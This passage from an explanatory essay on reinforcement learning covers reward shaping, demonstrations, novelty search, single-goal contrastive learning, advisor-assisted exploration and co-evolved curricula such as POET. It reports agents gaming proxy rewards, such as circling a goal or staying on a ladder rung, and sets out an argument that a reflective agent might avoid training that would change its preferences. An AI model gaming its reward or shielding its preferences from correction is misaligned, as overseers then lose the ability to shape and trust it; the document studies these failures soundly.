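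The robots also learned behaviour that the travel score didn't reward. Nelson replayed one game from the same starting positions with controllers from different generations of a staged population. By generations 250 and 350, the robots could travel indefinitely without getting stuck, but they didn't find the other team's goal within the time limit. From generation 450 onwards, they appeared to search the maze by following the left-hand wall, and each replay ended with a winner. Robots that travelled well already had the maximum travel score, so they probably evolved to search because winning was rewarded.

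### Potential-based shaping

Some designers want to keep an extra reward in place throughout training, but the robot may then collect it forever. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an agent rewarded for moving closer to the goal learned to circle it, gaining reward on each approach without reaching it.

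A small invented example shows why. A robot starts at A, one step from B, and B is one step from the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 and ends the trial. The discount $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for every step towards the goal. A robot that goes straight there earns 1 on its first step and 2 on its second, worth $1 + 0.9 \times 2 = 2.8$ in total. One that walks back and forth between A and B forever earns

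$$1 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.81} \approx 5.3.$$

The best policy under this bonus never reaches the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of extra reward avoids the problem. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which estimates how promising the state is. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an additional

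$$F = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In the example, let the potential be 0 at A, 1 at B and 0 once the trial is over. Stepping from A to B earns an extra 0.9. Stepping back brings a penalty of 1, discounted to 0.9 because it comes one step later, so the loop earns nothing overall. On the direct route, the step into the goal brings the same penalty, which cancels the earlier gain and leaves the goal's original value of 0.9. Going straight to the goal is again the best policy.

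The same cancellation happens on any path. Over $T$ steps, every potential between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

$\Phi(s_0)$ is the potential of the starting state, so the robot's choices can't affect it. The other term shrinks to zero if the trial never ends, and the designer can remove it from trials that do end by giving every final state a potential of zero. The extra rewards then add the same amount to every policy's total, so the policies' ranking doesn't change. This holds even if the potentials are badly wrong, although they can then slow learning.

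Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other form of added reward can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. They trace some well-known failures of shaping to such rewards and show how to build potentials from the distance to the goal or the number of subgoals reached.

However, the cancellation limits how much this kind of shaping can help a robot that never succeeds. If the potential in the corridor is the number of correct choices so far, and we ignore the discount for simplicity, a robot that makes 19 correct choices gains 19 and then loses 19 when its last choice ends the trial. Its total is zero, the same as for a robot that goes wrong immediately. The two robots are still tied under an evolutionary method that compares whole trials, and REINFORCE in its simplest form still multiplies its gradient by zero.

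An actor-critic learner, which updates after individual steps, does get a signal, because each correct choice earns 1 immediately. But the signal fades once the critic has learned to predict the loss that will follow. Potential-based shaping therefore helps step-by-step learners early in training. To break ties between whole trials, an extra reward has to change their totals, as Nelson's travel score does, and the designer then needs another way to keep it from outweighing success.

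### Demonstrations

A demonstration gives the robot a success that it didn't have to find. The record contains the state at each step and the action $a_t^*$ that the demonstrator took there. The simplest form of imitation changes the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t^* \mid s_t),$$

which makes the demonstrated actions more likely. This is the REINFORCE estimate with a reward of 1 and the demonstrator's actions in place of the robot's. The demonstration thus provides the update that the robot's own first success would have provided.

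The robot doesn't have to copy the demonstrations perfectly. If imitation raises the probability of each correct choice in the corridor from 0.5 to 0.8, the robot reaches the end about once in 87 trials. It then gets rewards from its own trials, and reinforcement learning can make it better than the demonstrator. The program in the opening section that traced causes and effects through a graph learned in this order.

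The designer needs demonstration records that the robot can use. A video of a person pushing a ball doesn't contain the motor commands that would make a robot's arm do the same. Demonstrations also cover only the situations that the demonstrator got into. A skilled demonstrator rarely makes mistakes, so the records may not show how to recover from the many mistakes that a robot will make when it starts learning.

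Language models start with a great deal of imitation, because they are first trained to predict text that people wrote. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) applied reinforcement learning to such a model without separate training on worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. It could already solve some problems, so it could learn from its own successes, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages.

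DeepSeek-AI trained a second model on thousands of long worked solutions first, partly to avoid an unstable start. This model reached 79.8%, but it also went through further rounds of training, so the difference between the two models' scores doesn't measure how much the demonstrations helped. The first model's result suggests that demonstrations matter most when the initial success rate is close to zero, and less when the learner already succeeds occasionally.

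### When the aid becomes the goal

The main objection to all these aids is that the agent may learn to pursue the aid and neglect the task. The bicycle did this, and so did an agent in a boat-racing game that earned reward for hitting targets along the course. It learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap. Marklund and colleagues show that even a small error in the reward can cause this.

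Their example has three states. In the waiting state the agent earns 0, and when it tries to leave it succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Leaving takes it to an intermediate state, the means, which costs 1 per step. From there it can stay where it is or move on to the goal, which earns a large reward $M$ and sends it back to the waiting state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step. The best policy always moves on. One round takes $1/\epsilon$ steps of waiting on average, plus one step at the means and one at the goal, and it earns $M - 1$. The average is therefore

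$$\frac{M-1}{1/\epsilon + 2} = \frac{\epsilon(M-1)}{1+2\epsilon}.$$

With $M = 100$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 0.97 per step.

Suppose the designer, who knows that the agent must pass through the means, gives it a reward of 5 there instead of −1. Going round then earns an average of $105/102$, or about 1.03 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The best policy under the new reward therefore stays there forever. By the designer's original measure, it averages −1 per step, the worst possible. A reward at the means has this effect whenever it exceeds about 0.99, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

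The designer's mistake is an easy one to make, because the means really is valuable. Thanks to the reward it leads to, its value is about 97 higher than that of the waiting state, even though being there costs 1. Marklund and colleagues call it *conflation* when a reward mixes the two:

$$\hat r = (1-\beta)\, r + \beta V_*,$$

where $r$ is the true reward, $V_*$ is the value under the best policy and $\beta$ is the degree of mixing. (Their definition also allows the result to be rescaled or shifted by a constant.) With the numbers above, a $\beta$ of just over 2% is enough to keep the agent at the means. They prove that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the agent ends up there if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

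This can also happen when a program infers the reward from people's choices between short pieces of behaviour, a common alternative to writing it by hand. People tend to prefer a piece that leaves the agent well placed to earn reward later, but the program treats the preference as evidence of reward already earned. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose this way between single steps, and the program has unlimited data covering all the states, the reward it infers is the value function plus a constant.

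They connect this to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to cross a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The environment is vulnerable because the agent can't visit the highly rewarded states often and can linger in states that are valuable but earn well below the average. Many practical tasks have both features, since finishing a job usually ends it. But the theorem covers only the three-state example, so it proves that a small bonus can be disastrous without showing how often one is. The researchers also say that their exact definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases.

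Potential-based shaping uses the same knowledge but avoids the trap. Here each state's potential is its value, and there is no discount because the measure is an average. The agent then gets an extra 97 for entering the means, nothing extra for staying there, and about 2 for moving to the goal, and it loses about 99 for returning to the waiting state. These additions cancel over each round. An agent that stays at the means still gets −1 per step, and one that goes round still gets 0.97.

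A related proposal replaces the reward with the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much worse it is than the best action. According to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found that this also preserves the best policies if the advantages are exact, but that agents did poorly in tests when the advantages were only approximate. Potentials don't have to be accurate, because they supplement the original reward instead of replacing it.

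Moving the start of the corridor or lengthening a pole avoids the trap because it adds no reward for steps toward the goal. The learner can still pick up habits that suit only the early stages, so the last stage has to be the real task. Demonstrations also avoid the trap if they only set the initial policy. But if training keeps rewarding similarity to the demonstrator, copying remains part of the agent's objective.

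The rescue robot is a less clear case. Its final arbitrator earned up to 1 point of fitness for each of the three parts, based on the share of time in which it selected the network designed for that part. It earned nothing for completing the rescue. Because the part in the room was also capped at 1 point, staying there longer couldn't earn more. But an arbitrator that used a network outside its intended part would have lost fitness, even if that worked better. Duarte and colleagues accept that dividing the task in advance may prevent evolution from finding simpler, unforeseen solutions.

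Any win outranks Nelson's travel score, so a controller can't score higher by travelling instead of winning, but a population that never won would only get better at travelling. The fitness records couldn't show how well the winners played, because the controllers were playing one another. Nelson therefore tested the evolved controllers in tournaments of 240 games against a hand-written program that played no part in their training. In a challenging maze, they could win a modest majority of the games.

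## Exploring before any reward has been found

A designer who doesn't know enough about a task to supply easier stages, extra rewards or demonstrations can still use the differences between failed trials. Robots that fail in the corridor with 20 choices all earn zero, but they stop in different places. A search that favours unfamiliar behaviour would keep a robot that got further than the rest.

### Novelty search

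Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley introduced *novelty search* in 2008 and described it at length in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). It is an evolutionary method that ignores the objective when it selects which controllers to keep. The designer first decides how to describe a behaviour. For a robot in a maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when time ran out. The difference between two behaviours is then the distance between two points on the floor. The novelty of a controller $x$ is its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours:

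$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(\mu_i)\big).$$

Here $b(x)$ is the description of what $x$ did, and $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are its nearest neighbours among the current population and an archive of earlier controllers. The most novel controllers reproduce, and the program adds some of them to the archive so that the search doesn't keep returning to old behaviours. The program checks separately whether any robot has reached the goal.

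Suppose four earlier robots in the corridor made 0, 1, 1 and 2 correct choices, and $k = 2$. A new robot that makes one correct choice has two neighbours at distance zero, so its novelty is zero. A robot that makes five has its nearest neighbours at distances 3 and 4, so its novelty is 3.5. As the archive fills with robots that made five correct choices, only going further counts as new, so the search moves down the corridor.

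Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search in a simulated maze whose dead ends passed close to the goal. Selecting robots by their distance to the goal could therefore reward them for entering dead ends, and the evolutionary algorithm solved the maze in only 3 of 40 runs. The same algorithm solved it in 39 of 40 runs when it selected for novelty. But when they opened the outer wall, novelty search rarely succeeded, because robots could always reach somewhere new by wandering outside.

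### Keeping fitness as well as variety

Novelty search also throws away the guidance that fitness provides once some robots start to succeed. Mouret and Doncieux (2009) kept fitness and gave each controller a second score for *behavioural diversity*, its average distance from all $N$ members of the current population:

$$D(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{dist}\big(b(x),\, b(x_j)\big).$$

They compared controllers on fitness and variety using a multi-objective method, which ranks one controller above another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. If neither ranks above the other, the method can keep both. Adding the two scores together would have required choosing how much variety is worth in units of fitness.

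For example, suppose the description records which of three lights a robot has reached, and the distance between two descriptions is the number of lights on which they differ. Two robots reach no lights and another reaches one, but all have zero fitness because the task requires reaching all three lights. The robot that reached a light has a diversity of 2/3 and the others have 1/3, so it ranks first. If a later robot completes the task, no robot with zero fitness can outrank it, however unusual that robot's behaviour is.

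Mouret and Doncieux tested behavioural diversity on a simulated light-seeking robot and compared it with a method that gave evolution several intermediate goals. The two produced similar results, although behavioural diversity provided less direction. That is encouraging for a designer who can't name the intermediate goals. But part of the population continues to be used for behaviour that is merely different, whereas the travel score that Nelson used for Capture the Flag stops mattering once enough controllers win.

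### What counts as a new behaviour

Both methods still require some knowledge, because the designer has to choose the description. If a robot has to pick up a ball but the description records only where the robot ends up, lifting the ball gets the same description as standing next to it, so the search may discard the lift.

Recording more detail greatly increases the number of behaviours the robot could explore. If each number in the description can take ten distinguishable values, two numbers allow 100 different behaviours and six allow a million. Most of this variety may have nothing to do with the task. For example, a legged robot can fall over in a great many ways, and each would count as a new behaviour.

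Sources of randomness can also attract an agent that seeks novelty. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) call these "stochastic traps" in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*. For example, a screen full of static shows a new picture every time the agent looks, but the agent learns nothing useful from it. The agent can avoid some of these traps by averaging over many trials or by estimating how much of the surprise is due to chance.

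### One hard goal and no reward

A learner can also build its own description of behaviour from its experience. Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2025), in *A Single Goal Is All You Need*, did this with simulated robots. They gave each robot one observation of the finished task, such as a block in the correct bin, and the robot had to learn how to reach that state without rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

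The algorithm is a small change to a method called *contrastive reinforcement learning*. The robot's critic turns each pair of state $s$ and action $a$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and each possible future state $s_f$ into another, $\psi(s_f)$. It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum, $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)$, should be high if taking action $a$ in state $s$ tends to lead to $s_f$.

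To train the critic, the program picks a moment from a recorded trial and a state that occurred later in the same trial. It mixes this real future with states drawn from elsewhere in the records and trains the critic to pick it out. Leaving aside a small extra term that keeps the scores under control, training increases

$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s^+)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\phi(s,a)^\top \psi(s_j)}},$$

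where $s^+$ is the real future and the sum covers all the candidates. With only two candidates, scores of 2 for the real one and 0 for the other give the real one a probability of about 88%. Every trial leads somewhere, so every trial provides this kind of training data, even if the robot never touches the block. A failed attempt to reach the bin is still a correct example of how to reach the place where the hand ended up.

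The policy learns to choose actions with high scores for a variety of goals, which the program takes from states the robot has already visited. But when the robot collects new data, the program always gives it the hard goal. Liu and colleagues made only this change to contrastive reinforcement learning, in which the robot normally practises on goals of varying difficulty.

The researchers had expected the method to fail, because the critic's scores for a goal are meaningless until the robot has reached it, and nothing in the algorithm explicitly encourages exploration. Liu told Schwarz that the method "seems like a stupid idea" (*Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*, 2025).

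They tested it on three tasks with a robot arm (putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg) and on a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random never succeeded at any of them.

| Task | Trials before the first success, on average | Random trials, all unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| Put the lid on the box | 3,197 | 600,000 |
| Move the block between bins | 9,329 | 600,000 |
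| Insert the peg | 15,895 | 600,000 |
| Reach the end of the spiral maze | 11,724 | 400,000 |

The averages cover five runs per task, each with different random starting values. Liu and colleagues plot the success rates over training and don't state final percentages, but they report that every run solved the arm tasks. The robots learned to move the hand, then to push the object, and then to pick it up, all before they had completed the task once.

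On all four tasks, training on the single goal produced considerably higher success rates than training the same algorithm on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals that people had chosen. When Liu and colleagues used an easy goal in the spiral maze instead, the two approaches performed about equally well.

They also compared their method with three versions of soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The first received a reward only near the goal. The second received the same reward but also treated each failed attempt as a success at reaching the place where it ended. The third received a graded reward for progress. They also tested another method, RIS, which predicted a halfway point and learned to reach that too. These methods rarely reached the goal, except for RIS in the spiral maze.

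The robot rarely completed the task with graded rewards, which is surprising because its reward rose throughout training. Other researchers had already solved these arm tasks with graded rewards, so the comparison doesn't show that such rewards can't work. The robot may have failed because of the settings or the length of training.

The robot learns without feedback in the sense that it never receives a score, but the designer still has to describe the finished state in the same terms as the robot's observations, including the position of the block. This is easy in a simulator but much harder for a task such as tidying a room, which has many acceptable end states.

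The goal also doesn't specify how the robot should reach it. In the bin task, the robot learned in one run to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it into the other bin, and in another run to lift the block and lower it gently. Schwarz describes a robot that dropped the block and then hit it into the box like a table-tennis ball. All of these count as successes, because the robot only has to come close enough to the goal at some point in the trial. A designer who wanted the block to arrive undamaged would need another test.

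### Why failure moves the robot on

Liu and colleagues couldn't explain why the robots explored, but they ruled out the possibility that the policy was simply specialising in the hard goal. If it were, training it only on that goal should have helped, but it made performance worse. When they replaced the critic's two lists of numbers with a single network that scored the state, action and goal together, the advantage of using a single goal disappeared, which suggested that the lists were driving exploration.

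Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, developed this into an explanation. They assume that training makes $\phi(s,a)$ equal to the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow. If $g$ is the goal, the score that the policy maximises is then

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(g) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right].$$

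This has the same form as an ordinary sum of discounted rewards, where the reward in each state is $\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)$, the similarity between the critic's representations of that state and the goal. So the robot has a reward, although nobody wrote one, and it heads for states whose representations are similar to the goal's.

At the start of training, the critic can't tell states apart, so they all resemble the goal. Suppose that every list has a length of 1 and a component of 0.9 in the direction of the goal. That component adds the same amount to every candidate's score, so it doesn't help the critic pick out the real future, and it leaves a length of only $\sqrt{1 - 0.9^2} \approx 0.44$ for the differences between states. Training therefore gradually shrinks the shared component in places the robot visits without finding the goal, and unvisited places become more attractive by comparison.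 When the robot reaches the goal, the goal becomes a real future of the states on the way there. Those states then become more similar to the goal, and the robot tends to repeat the route.

Bastankhah and colleagues tested this in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. They replaced the neural networks with a table of short lists of numbers, one for each state. Before the first success, states the agent visited more often became less similar to the goal, and afterwards they became more similar, as the theory predicts. When the table held a separate similarity score for each pair of states instead, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples. The short lists therefore seem to matter more than the neural networks.

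They also changed the critic's descriptions directly. When they made a patch of a four-room maze look like the goal, the agent often took a detour through the patch, even in trials where it later reached the real goal. When they gave one room a description opposite to the goal's, the agent avoided that room and found another route. This is good evidence that similarity to the goal drives the behaviour. But the agent relies on the critic's descriptions, which can be wrong, so agents that started close to the real goal sometimes went to a more distant region that resembled it.

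The explanation is still incomplete. The proof that visited states lose their similarity requires lists of fixed length, but the original experiment used lists of varying length. There is also no guarantee of how quickly the agent will find the goal, and in the worst case it might have to search everywhere. The two papers also report different results for goals that don't exist. In the table version, an agent with an imaginary goal eventually went through all four rooms. In the original experiment, an agent with an unreachable goal headed towards it, got stuck and explored rather little. Neither paper resolves this difference.

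Other researchers have extended the approach to walking robots and to groups of agents. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang and Bortkiewicz, 2025) used networks of up to 1,024 layers for contrastive reinforcement learning, instead of the usual two to five, and improved performance 2 to 50 times on simulated tasks. It studied the underlying algorithm with commanded goals in general, so it didn't test whether a single hard goal is best. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) continues the search for complex exploratory behaviour without an external reward.

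### Data that confirm the policy

Exploration can also stop too early, because an agent's policy determines which data it learns from. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that shops online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often, collects more data about Amazon's pages and gets better at using them. Eventually it visits only Amazon, even if another shop has much better prices.

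They describe the end point as parameters $\theta^*$ that satisfy

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta^*)}\big[\mathcal{L}(Z, \theta)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}(\theta^*)$ is the distribution of data $Z$ that the agent collects with those parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ is its error. Training on these data leads back to the same parameters, which produce the same data again. Jiang and colleagues call this a bootstrap problem too, although here the agent may already be earning plenty of reward.

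Suppose shop A saves 10 on average and shop B saves 12, but the assistant's only visit to B happened to save 5. If it always picks the shop with the higher estimate, it will go to A forever. More data won't help, because each visit to A only makes an already correct estimate more precise and doesn't correct the estimate for B. An occasional visit to a random shop would solve this, but occasional random choices would help much less in the corridor.

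Jiang and colleagues argue that ordinary exploration may be enough to escape such a fixed point within a fixed simulator, but that it can't discover what the simulator leaves out. They therefore want a separate process that looks for new data on which the agent performs badly. The best possible policy is also a fixed point, so reaching one isn't always a failure, but the agent's own data can't show whether it has found that policy or merely stopped exploring.

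The single-goal robot avoids settling too early because failure makes it less likely to return to familiar places. But it explores less once it succeeds reliably, so a robot that has learned to flick the block may be unlikely to discover the gentler method.

An agent might even deliberately avoid a reward that would change its preferences. Suppose an agent was trained with a reward of 1 for each raspberry it collects, and a blueberry worth 100 lies at the end of a maze. However large the blueberry's reward is, it can't train the agent to seek blueberries if the agent never enters the maze. Some researchers argue that a sufficiently reflective agent could foresee that getting the blueberry would change its preferences, and stay away to protect its preference for raspberries. Others object that an agent able to predict this change would also predict the reward of 100 and go to get it. Who is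 right depends on whether the agent acts on the reward it predicts or on its existing preferences.

### Actions with no second attempt

All these methods assume that the robot can fail many times. If a physical robot needed 15,895 trials to insert its first peg, at one minute each, the trials would take 11 days without a break. Somebody would also have to put the peg back each time. Damage is a more serious problem. If each untried action has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 of them. Seeking novelty increases this risk, because a fall down the stairs counts as new behaviour.

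The usual answer is to practise in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. According to Jiang and colleagues, running many copies in parallel can provide billions of samples within a few hours. This assumes that whatever works in the simulator also works in reality. The difference between the two is called the *sim2real gap*. The gap was small for the rescue robot in the previous section. It may be larger for tasks that involve contact, such as inserting a peg, because friction and small errors in position matter more.

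Designers can make a policy more robust by randomly varying the simulator's settings, such as floor friction, during training. But this prepares the robot only for the variations they thought to include. If the simulator has no stairs, the robot won't learn to avoid them. A search for novelty may also lead the robot to errors in the simulator, because these produce behaviour that nothing else does.

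When no adequate simulator exists, the robot can ask for help before it takes a risk. Vanessa Kosoy (2019) analysed this approach in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* for environments with traps, which are mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. Suppose a button either doubles the robot's output or destroys its motor, and pressing it is the only way to find out. No exploration strategy lets the robot do well in both cases on its own, because it must either risk the motor or give up the possible gain.

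Kosoy's agent can hand a decision to an advisor, such as a human operator. It assigns a probability to each of several hypotheses about how the world works. From time to time it picks one at random according to these probabilities and plans as if it were true. Before acting, it checks whether the planned action could be a trap under the other hypotheses that remain plausible. If so, it lets the advisor act and watches. Because the advisor avoids traps, the agent can infer that the advisor's action is safe and update its hypotheses. Kosoy proves a limit on how far the agent's total reward falls short of the best possible, without assuming that the environment is free of traps or that the agent can start again.

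The proof assumes that the advisor never falls into a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in each state. This is a weaker requirement than expert demonstrations, because the advisor can be quite inefficient. But the advisor must recognise every trap, including those in situations nobody has encountered before. The proof also requires the agent's list of hypotheses to include the true description of the world, and it covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. A physical robot also needs enough time to ask for advice, which it may not have once it has started to fall.

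## Changing the task as the agent improves

The corridor is much easier to learn if the robot doesn't always start at the entrance. Suppose that a program picks the starting point at random before each trial, anywhere from 1 to 20 choices from the far end, with equal probability. An untrained robot succeeds from a distance of $k$ choices with probability $2^{-k}$, so its average success rate is

$$\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20} 2^{-k} \approx \frac{1}{20}.$$

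The robot succeeded once in a million trials when it started from the entrance. Now that it starts from different places, it succeeds about once in 20, although the program has no information about what the robot can do. Half of these successes come from trials that start just before the last choice.

The program also wastes many trials. Once the robot has learned the last ten choices, it learns nothing more from starts at a distance of ten or less, and it still almost never succeeds from a distance of 20. If the robot learns every choice it made on the way from one success, learning the whole corridor takes about 236 trials on average, compared with about 40 when a designer moves the start back by hand.

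To match the designer, the program would have to track the robot's progress. A robot that knows the last $m$ choices succeeds half the time from a distance of $m+1$, so that is a good place to start practising, and this starting point moves farther from the goal as the robot learns. Many researchers have tried to automate this, so that some task is always just within the agent's reach. They use the term *co-evolution* when tasks and agents change together and the score of each depends partly on the other. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only when at least two parts of a system change and each puts pressure on the other.

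### An environment that evolves around a robot

An early experiment changed only the environment. Sipper (2001), in *On the Origin of Environments by Means of Natural Selection*, simulated a small two-wheeled robot called a Khepera, with a fixed program that steered it towards light. The robot started in one corner of a square room with inner walls and had to reach a point near the opposite side. Sipper evolved a population of lamp layouts, each with seven lamps. With $d_t$ as the robot's distance from a point at time $t$, the score of a layout was

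$$f = \min_{1 \le t \le 1000} d_t(\text{halfway point}) + \min_{1001 \le t \le 2000} d_t(\text{goal}),$$

and lower scores were better. In 42 of 52 runs, the best layout scored between 18 and 22, in a room 1,000 units wide. Sipper mentions in a note that evolution had needed the halfway point to get going. So evolving the environment didn't remove the need to reward partial progress.

In a later experiment, Sipper also let evolution move the five inner walls, and added penalties for slow journeys and extra lamps. In all 50 runs, the best layout used a single lamp. In the two layouts Sipper shows, the walls are out of the robot's way. The best layouts had an average penalty of 351, compared with 806 when the walls were fixed.

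Changing only the environment works well for a warehouse whose owner can move the shelves. It doesn't help a designer who wants a robot that can get round walls, because the robot's program stays the same. An environment that scores well whenever the robot succeeds will also tend to become easier, so something else has to keep the task difficult. Sipper suggested letting the robot and the environment evolve together.

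### Predator and prey

In a contest between robots, each robot makes the other's task harder. Floreano, Nolfi and Mondada, in *Co-Evolution and Ontogenetic Change in Competing Robots*, put two real Khepera robots in an arena 47 centimetres square. The predator could see the prey, but the prey could move twice as fast. A contest ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 500 control steps (about 35 seconds). If contact $i$ came at step $t_i$, the scores over $K$ contests were

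$$F_{\text{prey}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{t_i}{500}, \qquad F_{\text{predator}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(1 - \frac{t_i}{500}\right).$$

The predators and the prey evolved as separate populations of small neural networks, and each network competed against the best opponents from recent generations. The first predators scored very low. Evolution still got started without an extra reward like the travel score in Capture the Flag, probably because two robots in such a small arena sometimes collide by accident, and the score depends on when they collide.

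In simulation, the two populations' scores began to rise and fall in turn within 20 generations. Neither side came to dominate, even when Floreano and colleagues ran the evolution for 500 generations. These scores measured only how each side did against recent opponents. To look for lasting progress, the researchers held a "master tournament", in which the best robot of each generation faced the best opponents from every generation. Later generations were not necessarily better than earlier ones, so the robots had not been improving steadily.

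The real robots evolved for 25 generations, which took about 40 hours. Their behaviour cycled, so the task kept changing without getting harder overall. At generation 13, the prey raced around the arena. By generation 20, it spun on the spot and dodged when the predator came close, while the predator circled back to hit the prey's side, where it had no sensors. The predators no longer needed to avoid walls and lost the ability within a few generations. The prey then went back to moving fast along the walls, and predators that missed it crashed.

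Biologists call this the *Red Queen effect*, after the Lewis Carroll character who keeps running and gets nowhere. One remedy is to save the best opponents from every generation and test each new robot against all of them. Floreano and colleagues cite experiments in which this produced steady progress, though the number of opponents grows with every generation. They also cite a comparison in which predators that evolved against one fixed, highly evolved prey did worse than predators that evolved along with their prey. So a changing opponent can be useful even if the improvement doesn't last.

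The simple score also allowed behaviour that a designer might not have thought of. Successful predators waited for the right moment to attack instead of trying to stay close to the prey. An extra reward for closeness would have discouraged this.

### POET

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues at Uber (2019), combined changing environments with agents that learned to handle them. Each agent was a neural network that controlled a simulated two-legged walker on its own obstacle course. A short list of numbers set the height of the course's stumps, the width of its gaps, the height and number of its stairs, and the roughness of its ground. The agent earned reward for moving forward, with small deductions for tilting its body and using its motors. A fall subtracted 100 points and ended the trial. A course counted as solved if the agent reached the end with a score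 of at least 230.

POET began with one flat course and one untrained agent. It then repeatedly trained every agent on its own course, and from time to time it created new courses as follows:

1. It selected the courses whose agents scored at least 200, which generally meant that the agent could reach the end.
2. It made 512 altered copies of these courses. For example, a first mutation could add gaps up to 0.8 units wide, and later ones could widen or narrow them by 0.4.
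3. It tried a copy of the parent course's agent on each new course and rejected the course if the agent scored below 50 or above 300.
4. It ranked the remaining courses by novelty, comparing their descriptions with those of current and past courses in the way that novelty search compares behaviours.
5. Starting with the most novel, it tried the agents from all the other courses on the new one, both as they were and after one step of training. The best agent got the course, provided that its score was also between 50 and 300.
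6. It stopped after admitting a set number of courses, and removed the oldest ones when there were more than 20.

POET also moved agents between existing courses. It regularly tested every agent on every other course, again with and without a step of training, and replaced a course's current agent if another did better.

The training method, called *evolution strategies*, works on the network's weights $\theta$. The program makes $n$ copies with small random changes $\epsilon_i$, runs each of them on the course, and moves the weights in the direction

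$$\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} E(\theta + \sigma\epsilon_i)\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $E$ is the score on the course and $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. The weights therefore move towards the changes that scored well. If all the copies score the same, the sum contains only random noise.

Wang and colleagues trained new agents from scratch on courses that POET had created and solved. On three courses with wide gaps, rough ground and high stumps, the best scores over five runs were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, far below the required 230. The agents had learned to walk up to a difficult obstacle and stand still, because falling lost them 100 points. Stopping improved their scores but kept them from learning to get past the obstacle.

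The researchers also tried a direct curriculum, which began on flat ground. Each time the agent scored 200, every obstacle setting either stayed the same or moved one step towards the target course. This often worked for the easiest group of target courses, but not for the two harder groups.

Both comparisons use courses that POET had already solved, so they don't show whether POET could reach a course that a person had chosen in advance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that POET can't guarantee this. The direct curriculum got only as many training steps as POET had spent on the target course and its ancestors. That total seems to leave out the steps spent on branches that led nowhere, which a designer with one target would also have to run. Each full POET run took about ten days on 256 processor cores.

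The evidence that agents need to move between courses is stronger. Wang and colleagues ran POET three more times without any transfers, and those runs solved none of the hardest group of courses. One transfer shows why moving can help. An agent on flat ground had learned to shuffle along in a crouch. Its copy on a course with small stumps kept tripping, and over several hundred rounds of training it learned to stand up and jump. When POET moved the copy back to flat ground, it eventually scored 349 there, while the crouching agent scored only 309 with the same amount of training. A curriculum that only moves agents from easier to harder courses would not have made this transfer.

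### GenEnv

POET changes its courses at random and then checks their difficulty. *GenEnv* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead trained one language model to generate tasks of the right difficulty for another, the agent. The tasks involved using software tools, carrying out household instructions in a text-based simulation, answering questions and planning trips.

In each round, the generator writes a batch of tasks along with a way to check the answers, and the agent attempts them. If the agent succeeds on $k$ of $n$ tasks, its success rate is $\hat p = k/n$, and the generator earns

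$$R_{\text{env}} = e^{-\beta(\hat p - \alpha)^2}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target success rate, which Guo and colleagues set to 0.5, and $\beta$ determines how quickly the reward falls as the success rate moves away from the target. With $\beta = 4$, a success rate of 0.5 gives a reward of 1, a rate of 0.3 gives about 0.85, and a rate of 0 or 1 gives about 0.37.

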